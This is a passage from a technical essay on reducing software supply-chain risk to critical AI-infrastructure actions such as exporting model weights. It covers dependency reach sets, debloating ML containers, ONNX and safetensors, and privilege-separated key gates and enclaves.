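The reach set does not rank its members. A first attempt at listing them will probably include most of a company's build system, the operating system, the GPU driver and several outside registries. A developer can rank these by what else an attacker would need after compromising each one. An attacker whose code is already running in the process needs nothing more, one who controls a build server has to wait for the next release, and one with a stolen maintainer account has to wait until the company installs a new version.

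A simple graph also cannot represent an action that requires two parties. If two engineers must approve a release, the edge to it belongs to the pair, not to either engineer alone. Edges are also easy to leave out. For example, the owner's token that could switch off LiteLLM's approval rules should have had its own edge.

Components that can only block the action belong on a separate list. A failed network switch can stop an export but cannot approve one. For actions such as revoking a stolen key, though, blocking the action does harm, so the switch matters a good deal.

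### What the existing methods miss

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, so it is a natural source of nodes for the graph, but it provides few of the edges. *Assessing the Threat Level of Software Supply Chains with the Log Model* (2023) points out that even a comprehensive SBOM is a static snapshot that omits the interactions during the build. *NodeShield* extends the SBOM with a record of each package's capabilities, such as access to files, the network or cryptographic functions. This record is useful, but without enforcement it describes only the current release, and a malicious release can use capabilities that aren't in it.

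The list of nodes may also be incomplete. Some Python packages include compiled libraries from other projects, such as OpenSSL, which a list of Python package names does not show. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found such libraries in only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular packages, or about 2%, but these packages affect 28% of PyPI through transitive dependencies. For example, installing the package scppin also installs igraph, which contains a copy of the XML library libxml2 that came from a Red Hat or CentOS system and has a known flaw. Vulnerability scanners tend to ignore or misjudge these copies, because Linux distributions often repair a flaw without changing the library's main version number.

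Call-graph reachability is a more detailed test, in which a tool reads a program's source code, works out which functions call which others, and checks whether any path leads from the program's starting point to a flawed function. *CAPE* (2026), a tool for ranking vulnerabilities, treats a flaw as a false positive if no such path exists. This can save a lot of work when the list of known flaws is long, but finding all the calls is hard in Python.

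Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, tested such verdicts by running two command-line programs that they also analyzed with Joern, a code-analysis tool. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the analysis found no path to 123 of 134 functions, but 113 of those 123 ran. In Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran. These are minimum error counts, since a function that did not run in the tests might still run in other circumstances.

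Most of the calls the analysis missed were ordinary Python. Sublist3r, for instance, puts its search-engine classes in a list and creates an object from each one, and the analysis did not follow the classes through the list. A few missing calls caused many of the errors, because one missing call hides everything reached through it. Adding four calls to asciinema's graph made 50 of the 113 executed functions reachable. The researchers also tried a rule that changes doubtful "unreachable" verdicts to "unknown". It caught 62 of asciinema's 113 errors and 15 of Sublist3r's 19, but none of the five errors that concerned security findings.

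These error rates do not apply to Python programs in general, since the researchers chose the two programs because Joern's call graph disagreed with one that people had built by hand. In a third program from the same benchmark, the two graphs agreed on all 23 functions that Joern could not reach, though nobody ran that program to check. Still, broader evidence suggests that the problem is common. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite a comparison of 39 Python projects in which PyCG, another call-graph tool, found only 49% of the calls made when the projects ran.

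Even a perfect call graph would be the wrong way to assess a malicious release. *CAPE* discards the links that record which package contains which function, because they would make every function in a package look reachable. That is reasonable for an accidental flaw, but for a malicious release, what matters is which package a function belongs to.

Runtime tracing avoids the problem of missing calls by recording what a program does as it runs. *GoLeash* (2025), a system for the Go language, runs an application in a trusted environment with tests or typical workloads and lists the capabilities each package used, so the list depends on the workload. *Machine Learning Systems Are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022), a revised version of their container study, used a tracing tool called Cimplifier to find the files that machine-learning workloads needed. The researchers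 had to modify Cimplifier because it missed some files that the more complex workloads opened.

A trace also records what packages did, which may be much less than they could have done. *ZTDJAVA* (2023) examined nine Java applications with 103 dependencies between them. Up to 46 dependencies could access files, but only four read a file and only one wrote to a file. Fifteen could run shell commands, but none did. Even 46 is too low a count for judging proximity, because a malicious release can add file access to a package that never had it. Still, so few dependencies used their access that a developer could probably remove most of these permissions without breaking anything.

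NIST's criticality analysis starts from an organisation's goals rather than its code. *Criticality Analysis Process Model* (Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues, 2018) describes how an organisation sets a procedure, ranks its programs, then the systems within them, then the components within those, and finally reviews the results together. The method comes from safety engineering and ranks components by how much harm their failure or loss would do. It works well for deciding which actions are critical, but less well for finding dangerous dependencies, because misuse of a component can do far more harm than its failure. For example, a failure in idna would stop some domain names from working, but an attacker who controlled idna would also control the export tool.

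NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* partly closes this gap by counting components as critical if they allow "unmediated access" to critical components or functions. Read strictly, this criterion includes every package in the export tool's process. An organisation that applied it repeatedly, to build systems and accounts as well, would end up with something close to the reach set.

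NIST's separate definition of critical software, which it wrote for US government agencies, would be less help. NIST's *critical software* entry covers software that has certain attributes, such as being designed to run with elevated privilege or to control access to data, and software that directly depends on a component with those attributes. The export tool would qualify, but idna on its own would not, because the definition extends from a critical component to the products that contain it, not to the other packages inside those products. NIST's *Critical Software Definition* also bases the test on the software's functions, "not its use", whereas proximity to a critical action depends almost entirely on use.

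### A worked example

A rough calculation with illustrative inputs shows how much the size of the reach set could matter. Suppose a service that approves exports runs 120 packages in one process, and for each package there is a 0.1% chance per year that the company installs a malicious release. If the packages are independent, the chance that all n of them stay clean for the year is (1 − p)^n, where p is 0.001. The chance of at least one malicious release is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is 11.3% for 120 packages.

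| Design | Packages that can reach the approval | Chance of a malicious release per year |
|---|---|---|
| One process | 120 | 11.3% |
| One process, after removing half the packages | 60 | 5.8% |
| Approval in a separate process | 5 | 0.5% |
| Separate process that believes the service's unchecked claims | 125 | 11.8% |
| Separate process, built on a server with 80 other packages | 85 | 8.2% |

Removing half the packages roughly halves the risk. Moving the approval into a separate process with five packages reduces the risk to that action by a factor of about 23, although the service still has all 120 packages and its other functions are no safer. These figures are for the risk that hostile code gets into a position to approve exports. The chance that someone then exports the weights is lower, since most of the malware of 2026 collected whatever credentials it could find and did not target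 export tools.

The value of p is a guess, and no single value fits every package. Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026, while most packages go for years without a malicious release. The ratio between designs depends less on p than the percentages do. If p were 0.01%, the chances for 120 and five packages would be 1.2% and 0.05%, a factor of about 24. If p were 1%, they would be 70% and 4.9%, a factor of about 14.

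Separation helps less in the last two rows of the table. In one, the separate process accepts the service's message that the user is authorised, so all the service's packages are back in the reach set and separation achieves nothing. In the other, the company builds the separate process on a server that runs 80 further packages, any of which could alter the result. If the same server built the original service, the correct figure for the one-process design is 18.1%, for 200 packages, rather than 11.3%. Separation then reduces the figure by a factor of only about two, and the build server becomes the main thing to fix.

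A shared publisher breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose one maintainer publishes 20 of the service's 120 packages, and an attacker is as likely to take over that maintainer's account as any other. The attacker then has 101 accounts to target instead of 120 packages, and the chance of at least one malicious release falls slightly, to 9.6%. But a single stolen password could bring in 20 malicious packages at once. Worms such as Shai-Hulud also weaken the assumption, because each stolen account makes the next theft more likely.

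Shared publishers do the most harm where a design relies on two components failing independently. Suppose the company requires two approvals for each export, one from the 120-package service and one from the five-package process, so that an attacker has to control both. If the packages are independent, the chance of malicious releases in both during the same year is 11.3% of 0.5%, or about 0.06%. If one maintainer publishes a package in each, taking over that maintainer's account is enough to compromise both, and the chance rises to about 0.14%. Both designs have 125 packages, so an inventory that lists packages without their publishers would show no difference between them.

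## Removing and replacing dependencies

Once a developer knows which packages can reach a critical action, the next step is to remove as many of them as possible. Debloating tools install everything as before, then delete the parts that a service does not use. A developer can also drop a package that nothing needs, or replace it with something smaller that does the same job. Most of the research is about debloating, which removes a lot of code, but dropping or replacing whole packages protects better against malicious releases.

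### Debloating step by step

To debloat a container image, a developer usually goes through four steps:

1. **Run a representative workload.** The developer starts the container and gives it the kind of work it will do in production.
2. **Record what the workload uses.** A tracing tool logs the program's system calls (its requests to the operating system), including every request to open a file.
3. **Delete the rest.** The debloating tool builds a new image with only the files in the log.
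4. **Test the result.** The developer runs the workload on the new image and compares the output with the original's.

Zhang and colleagues followed this procedure in *Machine Learning Systems Are Bloated and Vulnerable* (final version published March 2024). They debloated 15 containers that trained, tuned or served common models, using images from TensorFlow, PyTorch and Nvidia. DockerSlim broke the containers by deleting GPU libraries that the programs load while running, so the researchers used their modified version of Cimplifier.

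The study defines a container's bloat degree as the share of its size that debloating removes. If *s* is the original size and *s′* the debloated size, the bloat degree is (*s* − *s′*)/*s*. It ranged from 36% to 80%, and 13 of the 15 containers were more than half bloat. Five of them show the range:

| Workload and image | Size before and after | Bloat degree | Known vulnerabilities before and after | Critical ones before and after |
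|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning BERT, PyTorch image | 8.52 GB, 1.74 GB | 80% | 390, 20 | 4, 3 |
| Tuning BERT, Nvidia's PyTorch image | 15.10 GB, 3.28 GB | 78% | 1,836, 346 | 66, 54 |
| Tuning BERT, TensorFlow image | 6.34 GB, 2.22 GB | 65% | 1,612, 425 | 13, 12 |
| Training Mask R-CNN, same TensorFlow image | 6.34 GB, 4.04 GB | 36% | 1,612, 425 | 13, 12 |
| Serving ResNet, TensorFlow Serving image | 8.43 GB, 3.92 GB | 53% | 887, 8 | 0, 0 |

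The same TensorFlow container image was 65% bloat when used to tune a language model and 36% when used to train an image model. Bloat depends on the job as well as the container image, so a company has to repeat the procedure for each job.

Across the containers, Zhang and colleagues counted 1,051 packages from APT, 538 from pip and 203 from Conda. The workloads used none of the Conda packages, and at least half of the pip packages were essentially unused. In several containers, the workload needed only one 155-kilobyte file from libcudnn, a 1.55-gigabyte Nvidia library for neural networks. Debloating did not change accuracy in the three containers where the researchers measured it, and running times were nearly identical. Containers also deployed faster, with the time to download and start one of them falling from 216 seconds to 59.

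### What the vulnerability counts leave out

The number of known vulnerabilities fell by 66% to 99%, depending on the container, but the study's own tables suggest that security improved by less than this. Across all 15 containers (some of which share an image), known vulnerabilities fell by 76%, from 19,977 to 4,713, while critical ones fell by only 21%, from 250 to 197. The remaining flaws were in files that the workload opened, so an attacker was more likely to be able to reach them than the ones that were removed.

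Some of the deleted flaws were never a danger. In the container that served ResNet, 462 of the 887 known vulnerabilities belonged to a single package, linux-libc-dev, which contains header files used to compile software for Linux. Scanners list flaws in the Linux kernel against this package, but header files do not run. More than half of the reduction in that container's vulnerability count therefore came from deleting files that an attacker could not have exploited.

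Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023), in *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, object to such counts in general. If a flaw is known, installing the fix usually takes less work and carries less risk than debloating. If a flaw is unknown, debloating removes it only if it is in code the user does not need, and nobody can check afterwards whether it did. This is a good objection to the counts but a weaker one to deletion, because a company that has deleted a thousand unused packages no longer has to track and install fixes for them, and an intruder finds fewer tools on the machine.

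### Unused code inside shared libraries

If a program uses only a small part of a large file, deleting unused files won't make that file smaller. In the debloated machine-learning containers, up to 40 files made up 80% of the remaining size. All were shared libraries (files of compiled code that programs load as they run), ranging from 200 megabytes to 1.2 gigabytes.

*Debloating Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, describes tools that remove code from inside these files. RTrace records which library functions a program calls. In tests on 21 applications and 92 libraries, its F1 score was at least 0.92 on every benchmark, while the best existing tracer scored 0.74. The F1 score combines missed calls and falsely reported calls into one number, where 1 is perfect. A score of 0.92 still means some errors, and if RTrace misses a call,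 a debloating tool may wrongly delete the function.

MergeShuffle, another tool from the thesis, rebuilds a library from the parts worth keeping. It reduced file sizes by up to 60% and running time by up to 32%. It also removed up to 79% of "gadgets", short pieces of a program's code that an attacker can chain together to take it over without adding any code. Removing most gadgets may not prevent an attack, because an attacker may need only a few and those may remain.

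Most of the bulk is GPU code, which makes up 68% to more than 91% of each of PyTorch's four largest libraries (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2025, *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*). Nvidia does not publish the structure of this code, and a tracing tool cannot easily observe what runs on the GPU, so the paper's tool, Negativa-ML, monitors the CPU instead. Before a program can start a GPU function, it must request that function by name from Nvidia's driver, once per function. Negativa-ML intercepts these requests and records the names.

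GPU functions can start other GPU functions without going through the main processor, so the list of names is incomplete. However, Nvidia's compiler puts a function and any functions it starts into the same block of code, so Negativa-ML keeps the whole block if it contains a function on the list. It overwrites the other blocks with zeros, along with every block compiled for a different type of GPU.

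Zhang and Ali-Eldin tested the tool on four frameworks, including PyTorch and vLLM, with ten workloads and more than 300 libraries. It removed up to 75% of the GPU code and 72% of the CPU code, and reduced total file size by up to 55%. Peak GPU memory fell by up to 69.6% and running time by up to 44.6%. These are good but mostly economic reasons to use the tool. An attacker who wants passwords or model weights will probably go through CPU code. A company that buys a new type of GPU also has to debloat its libraries again.

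### When a rare input needs the deleted code

All these methods depend on the workload in the first step. If a legitimate but rare input needs code that the workload never used, the debloated program fails. Porter, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Combined Static Analysis and Machine Learning Prediction for Application Debloating*, call a debloated program sound if it does not crash and gives the same results as the original on inputs that are not attacks. Their example is a service that runs in a loop and calls an error handler when something goes wrong. The error is extremely rare, so the normal runs a tool learns from may never use the handler.

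An export tool has many such paths. It needs code to handle an approver's expired certificate, two requests that arrive at once or a full audit log disk. If the workload contained only valid requests, debloating may delete that code. The tool might then crash, which is inconvenient but stops the export. The outcome can be worse in Python, where many programs treat a missing module as an optional feature and carry on without it. If the missing module did a security check, the tool may approve the export without the check.

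*Software Debloating Landscape and Future Directions* (Alhanahnah, Boshmaf and Gehani, 2024) reviewed 48 publications and found this weakness across the field. Developers usually write test cases that show a program doing what it should, so debloating tools preserve the error-free paths and may remove the error handlers. A few tools try to compensate. Ancile keeps any exception handler that the remaining code can reach, and Carve sometimes inserts code that stops the program before it enters a part that debloating has made unsafe.

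The most thorough test of existing debloating tools gave poor results. Brown and colleagues ran ten of them on 20 programs written in C and C++, from simple file utilities to the web server nginx. On the programs of medium and high complexity, the tools produced a passable debloated version in only 22% of attempts. The researchers then used differential fuzzing, which feeds many generated inputs to the original and debloated programs and compares their behavior. Only 13% of all attempts had produced a program that was both sound and robust. Two tools even added libraries that the original program had not used. Some of the researchers had built two of the ten tools, and one of those two did not successfully debloat any program.

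These tools cut individual functions or instructions out of programs, which is harder than deleting whole files from a container, so the 13% does not estimate how often a method like Zhang's fails. But Zhang reports the same type of problem with containers, where existing tools missed files that programs needed during startup and often produced containers that did not work.

One way to avoid the problem is to keep any code that the program could call, which is safer but removes less. Of seven well-known tools that Porter and colleagues compared, only three were sound and kept all of a program's features. Their system leaves all the code in place but makes most of it non-executable, and predicts which functions the program is about to need. When a prediction is wrong, it checks whether the call fits the program's structure before enabling the function. The system blocked 82.5% of gadgets on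 average and slowed programs by 8.9%.

BLAFS, a file system in Zhang's thesis, can fetch a deleted file from a remote server when a program asks for it. This prevents most crashes but weakens the protection, because an attacker who can trigger a rare code path can bring back a flawed file. For a critical action, it is better to leave this option off, include refusals and errors in the workload, and make sure that a missing file always stops the action.

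### Deleting files and dropping packages

Debloating happens after installation, which is too late to stop a malicious release. Suppose a company rebuilds its image every night. The build server installs all the packages, runs the workload and deletes the unused files. If a publisher has released a malicious version that day, its installation script can run on the build server and copy the server's credentials before the debloating tool deletes anything.

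Tracing may even preserve the malware. A trace of LiteLLM 1.82.8 would have listed its malicious startup file, litellm_init.pth, as in use, and the debloating tool would have copied it into the smaller image. A company can keep new files out by reusing the list from an earlier, clean trace. Reusing the list would not have stopped version 1.82.7, whose malicious code was in a file that LiteLLM gateways already used, and it does not protect the build server.

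If the developer takes the package off the dependency list, the installer never downloads it, so its publisher can no longer affect the build server or the finished service. In the earlier example of a service with 120 packages, dropping half of them roughly halved the chance of a malicious release, but deleting half of the files in each package would not change that chance.

The most useful result of a trace may be a list of packages to drop. A package with a bloat degree of 100% is an obvious candidate. Sometimes the installer installs it anyway because another package lists it as a requirement. pip has an option to ignore such requirements, but the developer then has to maintain the full list of packages to install by hand and test it after every update.

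Developers can also look for direct dependencies that bring in many others, as FastAPI does. If an export tool can read signed requests from a folder instead of receiving them over the web, it may need neither FastAPI nor the packages FastAPI depends on. Developers should then check the complete list of installed packages, since another dependency may still require some of them.

### Exporting the model to a smaller runtime

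PyTorch is usually the largest dependency in a service that runs a model, and a developer cannot simply delete it. But PyTorch is made for both training and inference (running a trained model to get an answer), and inference alone needs far less software.

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a file format that describes a model as a graph. Each node is a standard operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and the connections show where each result goes next. The developer exports the model from PyTorch once, and any program that implements the standard operations can then run it.

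*InferONNX* (Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis) describes an inference service built on this principle. The service runs inside Intel SGX, a type of trusted execution environment (a hardware-isolated area whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read). The version of SGX it used had only about 100 megabytes of usable memory, too little for a full framework. The paper lists PyTorch at about 760 megabytes and TensorFlow at 1.3 gigabytes. The service instead uses Tract, a 46-megabyte engine written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors.

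The model's owner uploads an ONNX file to InferONNX, which encrypts it and stores it on disk. When a client sends a request, InferONNX loads the model into the protected memory, decrypts it and carries out the operations in order. The researchers chose not to compile each model into its own program, which would probably have run faster, because a compiled model is executable code and its supplier could hide something in it. An ONNX file only selects from operations that the engine already has.

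Memory was tight even with a small engine. The engine and its supporting files took up 59 megabytes, which left about 41 megabytes for the model. The researchers therefore split models into parts that the service loads and runs one after another. EfficientNet V2, a 451-megabyte image classifier, needed 77 parts.

| EfficientNet V2 | Result |
|---|---|
| Outside the protected area, model already in memory | 1.26 seconds |
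| Inside, model already in memory | 3.65 times as long |
| Inside, split into parts, compared with loading the whole model from disk | About 4 times as fast |

The slowdown comes from the processor having to encrypt data whenever it moves it in or out of protected memory, not from replacing PyTorch. However, Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis compared their engine only with itself, so their figures do not show whether it is faster or slower than PyTorch. They tested only image models on an ordinary processor. A large language model needs GPUs, which bring Nvidia's libraries and driver back in. The method is better suited to small models close to a critical action, such as a classifier that flags unusual export requests.

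A later system, described in *Trusted Yet Flexible* (Steiakakis and Vasiliadis, 2026), keeps Python but drops PyTorch. The complete software image for the protected area was 250 to 300 megabytes with Python, the numerical library NumPy and ONNX Runtime, a widely used inference engine. With PyTorch, it was over 800 megabytes. The Python version also slowed down less inside the protected area than a Rust version did. The time for the largest model rose by 97% in Python and 265% in Rust. The researchers think this is because the Python version reuses the same blocks of memory more.

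However, software size is a poor measure of how many people a company has to trust. Steiakakis and Vasiliadis installed Python from Anaconda, a large collection of scientific packages, and added the web framework Flask, both inside the protected area. Tract is small, but it has dependencies of its own. A developer who changes engines should compare who publishes the software each one needs, as well as its size.

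The framework also remains on the machine that does the export, where it handles the unencrypted weights, so a malicious release of PyTorch could steal them. Exporting is still an improvement because it happens once per model on a machine that needs no network connection, whereas the service runs all day and accepts requests from outside.

### Model files that can run code

Model files from outside are also dependencies, and some can run code. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can import any function by name and call it. An attacker can therefore write a file that rebuilds a working model and also runs a command on the machine that loads it. For this reason, Steiakakis and Vasiliadis consider pickle fundamentally unsuitable for untrusted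 models. Loading the model inside a protected area does not help, because the attacker's code then runs there too, next to the data.

By default, recent versions of PyTorch accept only a limited set of object types from a pickle file. This blocks simple attacks, but in 2025 a researcher found a way around the same restriction in earlier versions. A file format that has no instructions is safer.

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, is the most common choice. The file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header, which is plain JSON text listing each array's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The loader copies them into memory and has no function to call. A programming error in the loader could still be exploitable, but the loader is short enough to check.

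Safetensors stores only the weights, so the code that defines the model's structure has to come from somewhere else. Some models on Hugging Face include Python files for this, which run only if the user allows it. A company that runs these files gains little from the safer format. An ONNX file contains both the structure and the weights, so it avoids this problem unless the model needs custom operations, which require compiled code from another source.

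Converting an old pickle file requires loading it, which will run any hostile code it contains. The conversion should happen on a temporary machine without credentials or a network connection, and only the converted file should leave that machine.

### Copying or rewriting code in-house

When no smaller package exists, a company can copy a package's source code into its own repository. This introduces no new bugs, and the publisher can no longer change what the company builds. Pinning has almost the same effect, but a copy also lets the company delete unused functions and remains available if the original disappears. In 2016 a developer withdrew left-pad, an 11-line npm package that adds spaces to text, and broke builds at many companies.

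A copy goes out of date, as did the flawed copy of libxml2 that Alexopoulos and colleagues found inside a Python package. Someone has to follow the original project and transfer each security fix, which takes more work the more the company has changed its copy.

Writing a replacement used to be too expensive for most packages. An AI model can now write one for a small package, with tests, in minutes. The company can specify exactly the functions it needs, and nobody outside the company can publish a new version. A short replacement is also easier to read in full and may be short enough to prove correct.

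Several costs do not fall with the price of writing code:

- **New bugs.** A popular library has had years of use on strange inputs, and much of its odd-looking code is there because somebody reported a problem. A replacement starts without this history. The risk is greatest in cryptography and in code that reads complicated files from strangers.
- **Less scrutiny.** Outsiders noticed the LiteLLM malware within hours because so many people had installed it. A private replacement has only the company's own reviewers. For a package that one volunteer maintains and nobody reads, though, little is lost.
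- **Missed fixes.** A model may reproduce an existing library's method along with its flaws. When the library's maintainers publish a fix, no scanner will connect it with the company's code, because the replacement has a different name and no version history.
- **Shared mistakes.** If the same model writes fifty replacements and all their tests, it may misunderstand the same rule each time, and the tests will not reveal it.

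The coding agent also becomes part of the supply chain. It may install packages while it works, and it needs some way to submit its changes. It should have permission only to propose changes in one repository, unlike LiteLLM's agents, whose token gave them control of every repository. A person should read each proposed change before accepting it.

A developer can test the new code against the old package by running both on the same large set of inputs in an isolated environment and investigating every difference, much as Brown and colleagues did with debloated programs. The inputs should include malformed ones, and at least some of the tests should come from a published standard or the original project rather than from the model that wrote the code.

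### When a replacement pays

A simple calculation helps to show what cheaper code changes. Let *p* be the chance per year of a malicious release from the publishers that the replacement would remove. Let *f* be the chance that someone exploits an accidental flaw in the package, and *q* the same chance for the in-house version. *H* is the harm from a successful attack, and *c* is the yearly cost of writing, reviewing and maintaining the replacement. Replacing the package pays if

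(*p* + *f* − *q*) × *H* > *c*.

Suppose *p* is 0.1%, as in the earlier example, and the new code is as safe as the old, so that *f* and *q* cancel out. Suppose also that a replacement costs $10,000 a year if people write it and $2,000 if an AI model does, with most of the $2,000 going to human review. These figures are illustrative.

| Harm from an attack | Yearly benefit | Worth $10,000 a year? | Worth $2,000 a year? |
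|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50,000 | Yes | Yes |
| $5 million | $5,000 | No | Yes |
| $500,000 | $500 | No | No |

Cheap code changes the decision in the middle row. Where the harm would be very large, as with stolen model weights, paying people to write the replacement was already worthwhile, and the decision depends on *q*. If the in-house version is 0.1 percentage points a year more likely to have a flaw that someone exploits, the benefit is gone, however little the code costs to write.

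*p* also depends on which maintainers' packages the service still uses after the replacement. If the maintainer of the replaced package also publishes five other packages in the service, replacing that one hardly reduces *p*.

A workable rule is to replace a package if doing so removes a publisher from the critical action's reach set, one person can read the whole replacement in a day, the replacement's required behaviour rarely changes, and the package neither does cryptography nor reads complicated input from strangers. Before writing a replacement, the developer should check whether the task is necessary and whether Python's standard library can do it, since the company already has to trust Python's publishers.

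| Dependency of an export tool | Sensible choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| idna | Drop | All the company's machines have names in Latin letters |
| Library for reading YAML settings files | Switch the settings to JSON | Python can read JSON without extra packages |
| Client library for a model provider | Write a short replacement | The tool makes one kind of web request |
| PyTorch, for a small classifier | Export to ONNX | Inference needs only a fraction of the framework |
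| Cryptography library | Keep | A subtle mistake could let an attacker forge approvals |
| PDF parser | Keep, but move to another process | It reads complicated files from outside, and a rewrite would probably add flaws |

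## Moving critical actions into a small isolated part

Some large dependencies cannot be removed. A company cannot serve a language model without an inference engine, and an export tool with many users probably needs a web interface. In such cases, the developer can use privilege separation, which keeps the large software running but moves authority over the critical action to a small component. The large software can then only send requests to that component. As the earlier worked example showed, this can greatly reduce the risk, but only if the small component checks the information it receives from the large software.

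### One request, step by step

Suppose a company encrypts each model's weights with a separate data key. The web service, with its 120 packages, still receives export requests, notifies the approvers and copies files, but it has no data keys. A second program, called the gate, holds the keys, runs on its own machine and accepts only one kind of message. Each message contains the model's identifier, the destination's identifier, an expiry time, a serial number and two approvers' signatures over those four fields.

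When a message arrives, the gate does the following:

1. It rejects the message unless it has exactly the expected length and layout.
2. It checks both signatures against public keys in its own storage, and checks that they belong to two different people.
3. It looks up the destination in its own list of permitted clusters.
4. It compares the expiry time with its own clock, checks that nobody has used the serial number before, and records the number.
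5. It encrypts the model's data key so that only the destination can decrypt it, and returns the result.

The web service then sends the encrypted weights and the encrypted key to the destination. It never holds the data key or the unencrypted weights.

An attacker who controls the web service can refuse or delay exports, but they cannot change the destination, because the signatures would no longer match. They also cannot repeat an old request, because the gate has recorded its serial number. They can still send malformed messages to try to trigger a bug, so the message should have a fixed layout that takes only a few lines of code to read.

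A hostile web service can also mislead the approvers by displaying a request to copy a small test model while asking them to sign a request to copy the company's most capable model. The approvers therefore need to see the four fields on a device that the web service does not control. The software at the destination also needs securing, since it will be able to decrypt the weights.

Running the gate as a separate process on the web service's machine would be cheaper, but the two programs would share a kernel, so an attacker who got from the web service into the kernel could read the gate's memory. With separate virtual machines, the attacker would have to break the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. A separate physical machine removes that route too, but an attack could still come through the network connection, the machine's administrators or the system that builds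 its software.

### How a broad interface defeats separation

A component can be small and still do anything an attacker asks of it. The table compares four interfaces that the gate could offer.

| What the large part may ask | What an attacker who controls the large part can get |
|---|---|
| Run this command | Everything the gate has access to |
| Decrypt this file | Any weights encrypted with the gate's keys |
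| Sign the hash of this file | A valid signature on malware |
| Release this model's key to this destination, with two signed approvals | Only exports that two approvers have signed |

A gate that signs hashes has a narrow interface, and its code might fit on a page, but it cannot verify from a 32-byte hash whether the file is a legitimate release. LiteLLM's release pipeline had the same problem in October 2026. A signing component needs some independent evidence about the file, such as approvals from people who have examined it.

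Pirch and colleagues recommend narrow interfaces for AI agents too, with file writes, network access and the use of credentials going through specific functions instead of unrestricted commands. They also describe a less obvious attack, in which untrusted code changes the list of folders where the system looks for programs, so that a trusted component could start the attacker's program instead of a standard tool. The gate avoids this by starting no other programs.

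### VECODI: 34,865 lines to 1,523

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) applies privilege separation to a neural network on a microcontroller, the kind of small chip found in sensors and cameras. The chip has TrustZone-M, a hardware feature that divides memory into a Secure World and a Normal World. Normal World code cannot read Secure World memory and can call Secure World code only at designated entry points. The Secure World usually holds the device's keys and update mechanism.

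A developer who wants to protect a model on such a chip can put the model and all the inference code in the Secure World. The trusted code then includes CMSIS-NN, a large library of neural network functions, and a bug in that library could expose the device's keys. VECODI instead puts the inference code and the code that reads the camera or sensor in an intermediate environment called Shangri-La. This environment is in Normal World memory, but the Secure World controls when anything can access it.

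A customer who wants a result sends a signed request. It contains a counter, the input settings, an identifier for the approved code and model, and a flag that asks for proof of the computation. The chip then goes through these steps:

1. The Secure World checks that the inference code is loaded and idle, that the counter is higher than last time, that the customer has not reached the usage limit, and that the signature is valid. The limit makes it harder to reconstruct the model by querying it many times.
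2. It turns off interrupts, sets aside working memory, and opens the protected memory so that the inference code can run in it.
3. The inference code reads the sensor, runs the model and hands control back at a fixed entry point.
4. The Secure World erases the working memory, closes the protected memory again and updates the counter.
5. If the customer asked for proof, the Secure World signs a statement that covers the code, the model, the input settings, the result and the counter.

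Different mechanisms protect the model at different times. In long-term storage, its private layers are encrypted. When the Secure World loads the code, it compares the code's hash with the approved one. Between requests, the hardware raises a fault if other software tries to read the protected memory. During a request, no other software can run, because the chip has one processor core and interrupts are off.

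The researchers tested a ResNet image classifier on a board with 64 kilobytes of Secure World memory and 192 kilobytes for the Normal World.

| | Everything in the Secure World | VECODI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of trusted code | 34,865 | 1,523 |
| Secure memory for the model | 76.4 KB, more than the board has | None |
| Time for one inference | 1,160.93 ms (measured in the Normal World) | 1,161.76 ms |
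| Time to sign the result | About 230 ms | About 230 ms |

The conventional design did not fit on the board, so Kiri and colleagues timed it in the Normal World, without protection. Compared with that unprotected run, VECODI added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%. Setting up the environment took another 77 milliseconds and authorising a customer took 457, but a device would normally do these at most once per session. VECODI also saves memory by protecting only part of the model. It encrypts the last three layers, about half of the model's size, in storage and keeps a decrypted copy in working memory. The other layers stay readable in storage.

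The 1,523 lines cover four functions that the researchers added to Trusted Firmware-M, an existing software base for the Secure World. They do not include that base or its cryptographic code, so the whole trusted part is larger. It may be more useful that these lines stay the same when the developer changes the model, the sensor or the inference library, because somebody could test or verify them once and reuse them.

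The inference library is no longer in the TCB for the device's keys, but it is still in the TCB for the secrecy of the weights and the correctness of the results. The inference code can read the decrypted layers and write to Normal World memory, so a malicious release of the library could copy the layers out. Kiri and colleagues assume that the model's provider has made sure this code does not leak the model. The hash check stops anyone from changing the code later, but it does not help if the provider approved a malicious version. The threat model also excludes physical attacks, and the design does not suit programs that rely on interrupts.

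### Confidential inference for language models

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how a similar separation could work for large models in a data centre. It gives a reference design and a list of risks, but no measurements of a working system.

The design runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave. The hardware stops even the machine's operating system from reading the enclave's memory, and it disables debugging tools that could observe the program. The design is supposed to prevent harm from anything hostile outside the enclave, including the cloud provider's staff and the host's software. Programs on the host start the enclave and relay its network traffic, which should be encrypted.

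The enclave image contains no secrets, so anyone may inspect it. The weights are in ordinary cloud storage in encrypted form. To get the key, the enclave has to prove what software it is running, which it does through attestation. As the machine starts the enclave, the hardware computes hashes of its software, called measurements, and signs a statement containing them. The key is in a key management system (KMS), a service that uses keys on behalf of other programs and does not normally hand them out. The release of the key works like this:

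1. The host copies the encrypted weights into the enclave.
2. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the KMS through the host.
3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and sends the KMS an attestation that includes the public one.
4. The KMS checks the hardware's signature and compares the measurements with those of the approved enclave.
5. If they match, the KMS encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
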